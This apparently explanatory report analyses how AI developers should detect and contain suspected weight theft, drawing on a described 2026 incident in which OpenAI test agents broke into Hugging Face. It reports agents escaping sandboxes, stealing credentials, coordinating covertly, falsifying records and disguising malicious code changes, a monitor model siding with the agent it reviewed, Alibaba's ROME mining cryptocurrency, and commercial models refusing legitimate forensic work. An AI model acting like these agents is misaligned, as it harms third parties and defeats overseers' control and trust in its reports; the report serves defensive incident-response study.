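An hour may be too long to wait when weights are being stolen. At one gigabit per second, 45 per cent of a one-terabyte file would leave in that time, and at about 2.2 gigabits per second all of it would. OpenAI wrote these rules in response to agents that spent days on their attack. A developer that adopts them against weight theft also needs either a limit on outgoing data that makes the transfer take much longer than an hour, or an automatic cut-off.

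OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors on the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Better detection would not have been enough, since responders received the 27 June alarm 14 days before the break-in and decided to let the test run.

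OpenAI has also promised to clarify who has the authority, in incidents of this kind, to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify those affected, and approve the return to normal work. The last item is welcome after the restart of 7 July. The August report does not specify who will hold each right.

Whoever has authority to stop the machines must also be able to find them. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, which would have been useful between 20 and 29 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. A company with that ability would still need to decide who inside it may give the order.

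### Why let the first responder stop the work?

The case for letting the on-call responder order the machines stopped without consulting anyone first rests on three premises: delay can cause a permanent loss, a pause can be undone, and the responder knows enough to order one.

Delay can do irreversible harm when weights are stolen, because nobody can recall a copy. Other losses can also mount quickly, as they did on the afternoon of 19 July. OpenAI could replace the credentials that agents read after the alarm, but it could not undo the exposure, and each credential might have opened another system.

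The claim that a pause is reversible holds well for tests, which staff can run again, and fairly well for training, which can usually continue from its last saved state. It holds less well for a model that serves the public, because a request that fails during an outage may have been urgent. Long pauses are also expensive, even when nothing is permanently lost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covers the largest stop that followed the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* explains that the stop applied only to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A responder's two-hour pause would cause far less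 cost and delay, so the claim supports a right to order short pauses better than a right to order long ones.

Whether the responder knows enough is the most doubtful of the three. The on-call staff of 27 June looked at the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Their error is weak evidence that such decisions belong to someone more senior, because the senior staff who approved the repair and restart in July knew less about the message board and did no better. Pausing a run also requires less knowledge than restarting it. The responder needs only a rough idea of how likely a theft is and how much a pause would cost, whereas whoever restarts the run has to understand what happened.

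### How likely must a theft be?

A simple calculation shows how rough that idea can be. Let *p* be the probability that a theft is under way, *C* the cost of a pause, and *L* the loss if the theft succeeds. Let *q* be the probability, if the theft is real, that an immediate pause would stop it but waiting for more evidence would let it finish.

Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *q* × *L*, because a loss follows only if there is a thief and the delay lets the thief finish. Pausing costs *C* whether or not there is a thief. Pausing is therefore the better choice when *pqL* is greater than *C*, or

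*p* > *C* / (*qL*).

Take a pause that costs $2 million, an even chance that waiting lets the theft finish, and a loss of $2 billion. These numbers are invented, but they are not absurd for a leading developer. The threshold is then

$2 million / (0.5 × $2 billion) = 0.2 per cent.

On these assumptions, a responder should pause even if there is a 99.7 per cent chance that nothing is wrong.

In the earlier example, a single alarm from a monitor with one false alarm a day meant a 0.09 per cent chance of a real theft, which is below the threshold. Waiting would have an expected cost of about $0.9 million, less than half the cost of the pause. If a second, independent monitor confirmed the alarm, the probability rose to 45 per cent, about 220 times the threshold, and the expected cost of waiting rose to almost $450 million. Even when the two monitors shared a weakness, the probability was 0.8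 per cent, still four times the threshold, so a responder with two alarms hardly needs to know how independent the monitors are before ordering a pause.

The same holds over all 1,000 days, with one real attempt. If staff paused on every alarm from the first monitor, they would pay $2 billion for about 1,000 pauses to avoid an expected loss of $900 million. If they paused only when both monitors agreed, they would be slightly less likely to catch the theft, but they would avoid an expected loss of $810 million with about two pauses, costing roughly $4 million.

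The threshold depends on all of its inputs, but *q* varies the most. Suppose a colleague can check the alarm within an hour. If the thief needs another hundred days, *q* is close to zero and the responder should wait for the check. If the theft could finish within the hour, *q* is close to one and the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, barely above the figure for a single alarm. A responder who doesn't know how fast the data is leaving should find that out first.

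The size of *L* depends on whose losses count. An executive who counts only the company's own loss, say $200 million, gets a threshold of 2 per cent. Someone who also counts harm to the public and arrives at $20 billion gets 0.02 per cent, and a single alarm is then enough to justify a pause. People can therefore disagree about a pause even when they agree about the evidence. On 27 June the responders had no real doubt that the agents were active where they should not have been, but they seem to have underestimated the harm it could cause. A more accurate monitor would not have corrected that mistake, because it was a mistake about *L*.

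The cost of the measure matters just as much. In the following figures, *q* is still 0.5 and *L* is still $2 billion, and the costs are again invented.

| Measure | Cost | Threshold | Suitable decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one server | $20,000 | 0.002 per cent | Automatic cut-off or responder |
| Pause one test or training run | $2 million | 0.2 per cent | Responder |
| Halt most training for weeks | $200 million | 20 per cent | Executives |

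A single alarm is far more evidence than the least disruptive measure requires, but it does not justify the pause, and the long halt requires strong evidence. If isolating the server has cut the thief off, waiting before taking a larger step carries much less risk, so *q* falls and the thresholds for the larger steps rise. The commander and the executives then have time to make the decisions they are best placed to make. This is a reason to divide decision rights by how disruptive each measure is and to let the person nearest the alarm take the least disruptive steps at once.

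### Fatigue, deliberate triggers and commercial pressure

The formula assumes that the responder decides by calculation alone, but false alarms wear people down. A rule that requires a pause for every unresolved alarm could make this worse. If a pause costs $2 million and annoys a whole research team, someone with 30 minutes to decide has a strong motive to call the alarm false.

Fatigue from false alarms is a serious objection to paging people about everything, but a weaker one to letting them stop the work. OpenAI pages people around the clock only for the most severe alarms, and a company can require alarms from two different monitors before it wakes anyone. It can also ask anyone who dismisses a severe alarm to write down why, and have another person review a sample of those reasons. If dismissing an alarm takes as much effort as pausing the work, tired staff no longer have an incentive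 to dismiss it. Moving the decision to executives would not help, because they would soon tire of false alarms too.

An attacker might also exploit the rule. If an alarm reliably stops an expensive training run, a competitor or a hostile state could try to set off alarms on purpose, either to waste the developer's money or to tire staff until they raise the threshold. Ten pauses at $2 million each would cost $20 million. The risk is greatest with an automatic cut-off, because the software would respond to every alarm in the same way.

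Narrow measures limit the damage here as well. In the same example, ten single-server isolations would cost $200,000, which would hardly be worth an attacker's effort. Someone who can set off alarms inside a developer's network at will also usually has some access to it already, so a run of unexplained alarms is evidence of an intrusion and a reason to bring in a commander. An intruder who controls the monitoring itself is harder to deal with. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool. The company doesn't report that they used them to hide or invent alarms, but a responder can't rely entirely on a tool whose credentials have leaked. The power to stop machines should not depend on the monitor that raises the alarm, because an intruder could then take control of both at once.

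Commercial pressure is harder to prevent by design. The people who run a model know the innocent explanations best, but they also lose most from a pause. OpenAI includes its research team among those who must decide within 30 minutes, which could expose the others to pressure. The wording offers some protection because the teams must establish conclusively that an alarm is false, so one team with serious doubts should be enough for a pause. Responders who know this need less courage to object because they do not have to persuade the others.

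Executives face the same pressure on a larger scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the incident that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek, and the two-week halt suggests that he meant it. But the halt followed a public break-in, when continuing as before would also have hurt the company. Stopping would be harder if an ambiguous alarm came a week before a release and nobody outside the company knew about it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership may reject its safety advisers' recommendations, with board oversight as the protection against a bad decision.

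Executives are responsible for the company's survival and a responder is not, which justifies giving them a veto over a long pause but not over its first hours. An executive who cancels a pause at once can cause an irreversible loss, whereas a responder who pauses wrongly usually causes a delay. It is safer to let executives end a pause only after the incident commander has recorded what the investigation found and whether the cause is known. If they overrule the commander, the board's committee should receive that record before the machines start again, unless the outage is putting people in danger.

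## How to contain a suspected theft

Whoever has the authority to act on an alarm must choose among containment measures that range from slowing a model's replies to shutting down the whole service. Milder measures disrupt the service less but leave a thief more ways to take data out. No measure can recover data that has already left, so all of them become less useful the longer a transfer runs.

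### From slower replies to a full shutdown

The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the most drastic.

| Measure | What it stops | Cost to customers | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit output rates | Nothing completely, but it slows a theft that uses the model's replies | Slower or shorter replies | Yes, at once |
| Suspend accounts | Activity through those accounts | Loss of service for the account holders, who may be innocent | Yes, though an innocent customer may not come back |
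| Isolate machines | Copying from those machines, and attacks launched from them | Little, if other machines can take over the work | Yes, unless staff wipe them |
| Replace keys | Further use of stolen passwords and access keys | Failures wherever software still uses an old key | No, but there is rarely a reason to |
| Cut egress | Transfers over the closed routes | Anything from none to a full outage, depending on the routes | Yes |
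| Take the service offline | All theft through that service | No service at all | Yes, but not the lost time |

Limiting output only delays a theft. If a thief were sending weights out through a model's replies and needed ten more days, cutting output to a tenth would increase that to 100 days. It would also leave customers with a tenth of the service, so a developer would normally limit only the suspected accounts or servers.

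Suspending an account does little against a thief who has others. During the break-in at Hugging Face, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them on to other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, the digital passes programs use to recognise one another, and could then issue valid passes themselves, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the IT company noze. Suspending accounts would not stop them from issuing passes, but replacing the signing key would.

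Isolation works best when staff cut off all the affected machines at the same moment. The agents had self-restarting programs on eleven of Hugging Face's machines, so isolating one would have left the programs running on the other ten. Finding every affected machine takes time, though, and a thief can send out data in the meantime. A developer can immediately isolate the machines that store weights, then isolate the others when it has a full list.

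Responders should replace credentials after isolating the affected machines, because an intruder who still controls a machine may be able to read the new ones. It is hard to know which credentials an intruder has seen. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed credentials, and staff found the rest after decoding the agents' traffic, according to noze. Replacing only that first quarter would have left the others working. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about and then began a wider precautionary replacement, which was probably the right choice because the first search had missed so much.

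Blocking outbound network traffic is the most direct measure against weight theft, but blocking only some of it is unreliable. The agents communicated through ordinary public websites, so blocking addresses with bad reputations would not have stopped them. Allowing only approved addresses is safer but disrupts more legitimate work. OpenAI (2026) imposed strict controls on its infrastructure after the incident and accepted that they would slow its research.

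The disruption caused by taking a service offline depends on who uses it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran isolated environments for training its models. This delayed research, but OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. The same step would be far more disruptive for a company that serves customers from the suspect machines.

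### The four steps of Rinberg and colleagues

Rinberg and colleagues' paper is mainly about detection, but an appendix outlines how a developer could respond after its monitor flags some of a model's output.

1. The developer reduces how much output the users or systems concerned can receive. It also checks customers' identities, since a thief could otherwise get round the limit by opening more accounts.
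2. It quarantines machines or software versions that repeatedly produce suspicious output. Staff compare versions of the code and read the access logs to find out whether anyone has changed how the model chooses its tokens.
3. Staff contact the users behind the flagged activity, who can explain themselves and appeal. A harmless but unusual use, such as a new kind of creative writing, may have caused the alarm.
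4. If related alarms appear on several separate systems, the developer escalates to its incident response team and begins attribution, the work of establishing who is responsible. It compares the users, chips and software versions involved.

The last step comes late for weight theft. NIST counts an attempt as an incident, so a developer that follows NIST would bring in the response team once it had good evidence from a single system. Staff can identify the attacker later, because they don't need to know who it is to isolate a server.

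An alarm gives the developer a reason to read customers' conversations, most of which will be innocent. To protect customers' privacy, Rinberg and colleagues suggest in the appendix that the monitor first count suspicious tokens for each user under a pseudonym. The monitor calculates the pseudonym from the user's identity with a secret key that changes at short intervals. Staff look more closely only when a pseudonym's count passes a limit set in advance.

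Suppose the period is an hour and *B* is 50. Even at the highest rate in the paper's tests, a customer who receives 2,000 tokens in that hour would get about ten suspicious ones by chance and would practically never come up for review. But an accomplice who receives 40 suspicious tokens an hour would not come up either, and after 100 hours would have 4,000, spread over 100 pseudonyms that nobody has linked. A developer can reduce this risk by also counting suspicious tokens per server, which exposes no customer. Because the developer holds the secret key, the scheme protects customers better from casual curiosity than from a developer determined to identify them.

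The four-step order is too slow to stop a fast theft. In the earlier example, the compressed weights leave in a little over eight minutes. If staff cut the transfer rate to a tenth after five minutes, 60 per cent has already gone, and the rest takes another 33 minutes. If they quarantine the machine an hour after the transfer began, they are more than 20 minutes too late. If they had isolated it after five minutes, 40 per cent of the file would have stayed inside, and the stolen part would probably have been worth little.

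The order also makes little sense for a theft from a backup or through an employee's login, because there is no customer to slow down or interview. The responder should estimate how soon the thief could finish and skip any step that would not take effect by then. If nobody can make that estimate, isolating the machine first is safer, since staff can reconnect it within minutes if this proves unnecessary.

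### Watch the intruder or cut access at once?

If staff contact the thief in the third step, the thief will know that the developer has noticed something. Cutting off access has the same effect, which is one reason investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while.

The case for watching is that intruders often have more than one way in. If staff close the only route they know, the intruder may come back by another, and may first delete the traces that would have revealed it. Watching can show which accounts and machines the intruder uses and what the intruder wants. Hugging Face's experience gives this some support. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's description of agents that changed channels when it blocked them and returned repeatedly to earlier leads. Closing only one channel would have achieved very little.

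The case for cutting access is that a loss of weights is permanent, while staff can use good records afterwards to learn most of what they would learn by watching. Staff can also watch only what their monitors record, which is a particular problem with AI agents because they act faster than people can follow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and the few that worked were hard to pick out. It found reconstructing them by hand impractical even after the attack was over, so staff watching live would hardly have understood them.

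How much a thief could take while staff watch depends on how fast data can leave. At one gigabit per second, a thief could take 45 per cent of a terabyte of weights in an hour. If the developer's controls limit the thief to five gigabytes a day, the hourly loss is about 0.02 per cent, and watching may be worth it. Staff can also close every route out of the weight store and then watch what the intruder does elsewhere. The intruder may notice the closed routes, but the weights are much safer.

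The 2011 theft from the security company RSA is a good test of both arguments. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing code for the user to enter when logging in. According to slides from Boston University, they had more than 40 million users. Each token calculated its codes from the time, its serial number and a secret number called the seed. The method was public, so the system was secure only as long as the seeds stayed secret.

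In March 2011, RSA's defenders followed an intrusion in progress, but the intruders still stole SecurID data. According to *RSA Breach*, from the podcast Malicious Life, the company did not know afterwards whether the intruders had also taken the cryptographic key needed to decipher the data. In the podcast's account, RSA's managers considered keeping quiet because there might have been no real damage, but the chief executive, Art Coviello, decided to disclose the breach.

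RSA at first said that the theft would not allow a "direct attack" on the tokens. By June it had agreed to replace them wholesale, and people close to the company had confirmed that the intruders had the seeds, as the security blog Darknet (2011) reported. Coviello said RSA had not disclosed the full extent earlier because doing so would have shown the thieves how to carry out further attacks. That may have been true, but in the meantime customers were relying on SecurID logins that were no safer than an ordinary password against these thieves, the people most likely to attack them.

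Following the intruders at least showed RSA that SecurID data had been stolen, so it could tell its customers. But it did not show whether the thieves could use the data, which was what customers most needed to know. Cutting off access before the seeds were taken would have helped RSA far more than anything it learned about the intruders, even if it had then known less about how they got in.

RSA could also make the stolen seeds useless by issuing new tokens with new seeds, although this was slow and expensive. An AI developer cannot do the same for stolen weights, so the case for cutting access at once is stronger for weights than it was for seeds. Watching before cutting access is reasonable only when staff have closed the routes out of the weight store or know that the theft is slow.

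### What to copy before wiping a machine

Once a company has cut off an intruder, the quickest way to get clean machines and a working service is to wipe and rebuild the affected machines. If staff do this before copying the evidence, they may never find out whether the intruder took the weights, and the company then has to plan as if they were stolen.

Staff should disconnect a suspect machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its working memory disappears when the power goes off. They copy that memory first, since it can contain running programs, open connections and keys in use. Next they copy the disk and any logs that other systems hold about the machine, such as records of logins and of changes to access rights. They note who made each copy and when, and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Investigators then work on duplicates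 and leave the original copies untouched.

Some of the most useful evidence of weight theft is in records of how much data each machine sent, where and when. Weights are so large that a bulk transfer should stand out in these records, even if nobody can decipher the contents. noze reports that Hugging Face used such records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. The records are less useful for a server that already sends customers a terabyte a day, because a slow theft could go unnoticed in the normal traffic. Many companies keep these records only briefly, so staff should save them early.

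An intruder may also have changed the logs. Rinberg and colleagues suggest recording a hash of every request and reply in a ledger, signed with a key that exists only on a trusted logging device. Other systems store the hashes they encounter and periodically check that the ledger still contains them. A thief would have to compromise many systems at once to alter past entries unnoticed. The ledger has to be in place before an attack, and these checks don't detect entries that were falsified when first written.

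Copying a disk need not delay the service for long. At 500 megabytes per second, a two-terabyte disk takes a little over an hour to copy, and customers can use a fresh machine in the meantime. The copy will include any weights on the disk, so staff should encrypt it, limit who can open it, and think hard before sending it to an outside forensic firm whose security may be weaker than their own.

Saving evidence is also of little use if nobody studies it before the restart. OpenAI correctly preserved its package service's storage before the July rebuild, but the leaders in charge still did not know about the agents' message board when the tests restarted.

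### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face, a victim of the same agents, had to contain them without knowing whose they were. It published its first disclosure on 16 July and a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the recovered actions run from 2.28 a.m. UTC on 9 July to 2.14 p.m. UTC on 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly the last two and a half days of that period.

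Several security tools detected signs of the attack as it happened, but Hugging Face had given their alerts too low a priority, and nobody connected them in time. The company eventually detected the intrusion when a language model that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. By then, the agents had administrator rights over several groups of machines, which they had gained with a single stolen credential at 10.43 p.m. UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came more than 39 hours after that, when the security team had already cut network access. By noze's daily counts, about 94 per cent of the recorded actions took place before the day the team cut access.

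Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that slow weekend cover was part of the problem. Faster paging alone won't solve another problem it had, which is that a responder can only act quickly on an alert that somebody has classed as serious.

After the cut, Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, removed their programs and rebuilt the affected machines. It revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken, hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, but its disclosure omits the date of that report and the names of the agencies. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) could not establish whether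 or when the company had told the FBI.

Hugging Face did not need to know who the intruder was to contain the intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised from this reply that its own agents were the intruder. If Hugging Face had waited to learn who was attacking it, the credentials would have kept working for another week.

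The extent of the breach became clear in stages. On 16 July the company was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data. On 27 July it reported that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests. In late August OpenAI added that the agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Some of the evidence came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from their base on an outside provider's machines while it was stopping the attack. Cutting access therefore didn't prevent a detailed investigation, and another day of watching probably wouldn't have revealed enough to justify the risk.

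When Hugging Face investigated the attack, staff first gave the records to commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which unexpectedly refused much of the work. The models' safeguards react to malicious code whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. With its help, staff did in hours what would usually have taken days.

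Running the model in-house also kept the attack records, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need one, and a few days later published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). It did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams. Arranging such access in advance could prevent refusals, but the victim of a theft would still have to send sensitive records to another company while trying to stop data from leaving its own.

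## When the model itself is the suspect

Hugging Face could contain its intruder without knowing who it was. A developer whose own model set off the alarm needs to identify the cause, because the usual remedies for a break-in, such as replacing every password and rebuilding every server, would leave the same model working on clean machines. Other running copies of the model may behave the same way. The developer also has a commercial reason to keep using the model, and staff who investigate with AI tools may be using the suspect model to examine its own conduct.

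### How Alibaba's team misread an alarm

ROME is an agent that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained to write software and carry out other long tasks. Its developers describe an incident from that training in *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

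The team first took the violations for an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network control or an outside break-in, which was reasonable because both are far more common than a misbehaving model. But the violations kept returning, at irregular times and in several training runs. Staff compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions, which nobody had asked for and the tasks did not require. The agent had also diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. The developers' account of the incident mentions no theft of weights.

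Any responder can easily compare the times of the alerts with the times when an agent was running code. Suppose the agent runs code during a tenth of the training time. If the alerts had nothing to do with the agent, the chance that five separate alerts would all fall within those periods would be 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. A match doesn't prove that the model acted without human direction. An outsider could have planted instructions in the material it was reading, so staff also have to check what the agent received.

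The first warning came from the firewall, and a team that watched only its training measurements might have missed the problem for much longer. Afterwards the developers searched their logs for similar behaviour, sorted what they found into categories, and built training examples in which an agent responds safely to a security hazard. They then trained the model further, and their account mentions no decision to withdraw it.

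OpenAI made a similar mistake. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident primarily as a security issue. OpenAI later concluded that its models had resorted to forbidden strategies on hard tasks. Its staff had repaired the package service in July and then restarted the tests that had damaged it.

### Why one instance is evidence about the others

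Instances of a model are much more alike than human colleagues who do the same job, so when one instance is suspected of theft, the others may be suspects too. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the improvised message board when the attack on Hugging Face began, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

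The agents' circumstances still made a large difference. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A responder who catches one instance should therefore look first at instances with similar tasks and similar amounts of time.

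Rebuilding the package service erased the first message board but could not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the board existed, and training had rewarded using such improvised channels. After the restart, its agents soon found another way to leave messages. Later, a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Staff therefore have to deal with both what a model has learned and what it has left behind for others to find.

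### One run, one version or a whole family

A run is one execution of a test or training job. A version, or checkpoint, is one saved state of the weights. A family consists of versions with a common origin, including any that the developer has trained further for other purposes. Stopping a version requires more evidence than stopping a run, and stopping a family requires more still, because a wider stop usually disrupts more work.

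| What the developer stops | Evidence that would justify it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The behaviour seems to depend on one task or setup | Other runs of the same version may do the same |
| One version | The behaviour recurs with other tasks or setups | Related versions may have learned it too |
| The whole family | Related versions show it, or staff trace it to shared training | Staff may overlook a version, and other models may have learned from the family's outputs |

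OpenAI took about four days to go from stopping individual runs to shutting down a whole model family, and six days later it found a version it had missed. A developer needs a current list of its models' descendants, because compiling one during an incident gives a suspect model more time to act.

Even a complete list of weights may not capture a model's influence on other models. One model can generate training data for another, and the second may pick up the first one's behaviour without sharing its weights. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's public models in this way, because it was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI now plans to test internal models for misbehaviour when it uses them to train other models, which would catch some of these cases earlier.

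A developer can withdraw a model without deleting it. Investigators may want to run the model again under controlled conditions to find out why it misbehaved, and deletion would prevent that. OpenAI's quarantine of the research model bars even its own researchers from using it but leaves such tests possible.

### The 2023 framework for withdrawing a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early plan for restricting a model that proves dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down and even destroy it. The process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides what would trigger a restriction and who may order it, and arranges alternatives for customers who depend on the model.

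In one example, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people start using the model to power autonomous agents. Journalists then find such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the lower limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the restriction several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other controls.

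Approving critical customers in advance is probably the most useful detail. Without it, a company can always object that a withdrawal would endanger somebody, and sometimes that will be true. O'Brien and colleagues also expected companies to hesitate for fear of lawsuits, lost revenue and reputational damage, and because a rival that kept its model on the market could overtake them. They recommended contracts that explicitly allow such restrictions, and a common approach across the industry.

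The framework fits the events of 2026 imperfectly. It concerns models that customers use, whereas the main suspect at OpenAI was an internal model with no customers to block. For that model, the equivalent of restricting customers would be taking away the agents' tools, network connections or ability to work for long periods. The framework also depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download because nobody can enforce the restrictions on them, and the same is true of a stolen copy.

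Later proposals also cover models still in development. OpenAI promises severity-based thresholds for intervening in reinforcement learning. Depending on the behaviour, staff would contain the model immediately, or correct it during the training run or before the next one. The company's August report does not specify the thresholds. Even if a company had the technical means that the AI Kill Switch Act would require, it would still be unclear when the company must use them.

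### Would catching a model persuade its developer to stop?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted in 2024 that developers would use such means. In the essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Shlegeris imagined a company whose models do almost all of its intellectual work. Staff catch a model obviously trying to escape. People who already feared this would find the evidence conclusive, but their colleagues could reply that models do strange things all the time, that one case proves little, and that competitors will carry on regardless. The company might then keep using the model.

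Some events in 2026 support this. In June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were crossing their boundaries and let the test continue. Strange behaviour was also common enough that someone could dismiss a new incident as ordinary. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

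OpenAI's shutdown of the whole model family in late July is evidence against Shlegeris's view. The company accepted considerable cost without any finding that the agents had tried to steal weights.

However, few people used the research model, and OpenAI had never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, stayed on the market. OpenAI could reasonably defend treating the two differently, because Sol had played a smaller part and the test had disabled safeguards that customers' versions have. In a later experiment, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But a company that simply did not want to lose a product would also appeal to unusual circumstances, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

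The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Shlegeris's. A developer may withdraw a research model after its agents have harmed another company and the public has found out. No developer is yet known to have withdrawn its main product because of an escape attempt that only its staff knew about, which is closer to the case Shlegeris described.

### Did any weights leave?

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, some commentators demanded proof that the model had not copied itself to somebody else's computer. They conceded that such copying was unlikely, but argued that other dangerous industries have to show that they are safe, and that a company that had failed for days to notice its agents on the internet could not expect people to assume the best. They wanted similar proof after every escape from a test environment.

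Others thought the demand made little sense without some sign of a theft. They pointed out that an agent's commands run on one machine, while the weights are on separate machines that calculate the model's replies. Developers guard those machines much better and often limit how much data can leave them. An agent that has escaped from its sandbox would therefore still have to get into those machines to reach the weights, and trying to do so would probably set off more alarms.

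Developers normally use separate machines, which is a good reason to consider a theft unlikely, but this doesn't show that the separation held while agents were attacking it. On 19 July, agents had administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines. They had also obtained access tokens for the services that store the company's secrets and manage access to its cloud. The August report does not establish whether those tokens could have opened a route to the weights.

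The known transfers offer limited reassurance. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte download from Hugging Face, less than a thousandth of a terabyte. But agents had some form of internet access for about twelve days, from 8 July until OpenAI cut back outgoing traffic on 20 July. Sending a terabyte over that time would take only about 7.7 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of the capacity of a one-gigabit connection. A transfer that slow might never cause a noticeable peak in traffic, so investigators would have to add up the outgoing data over the whole period.

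A developer cannot offer absolute proof, but it can offer much stronger evidence than a general description of its network. It can list every place where the weights were stored, produce the access records for each, and show how much data left the machines that could reach them. Suppose that total was 20 gigabytes. A terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold takes up 62.5 gigabytes, so no complete copy compressed to that degree could have left. At the 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues also report, the file would take up only 10 gigabytes, and the records would not rule out a theft. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far an outside expert thinks the model can be compressed.

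A developer could prove that no weights left and still lack full control of the model, because someone with stolen access could keep using it on the developer's own machines. The developer should therefore also account for the computing time its models have used and find out who requested it.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the case on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.

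The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigation: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise. It covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ended six days before the agents gained their widest known access to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation therefore can't settle whether weights left.

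Agents had falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

Unreliable records weaken any later assurance about the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance the weights were stolen is one in 1,000. If the logs would reveal nine thefts in ten, finding nothing in them lowers that chance to about one in 10,000. If tampering reduces the detection rate to five in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about one in 2,000.

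Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the suspects, to analyse them. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second instance of Sol to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

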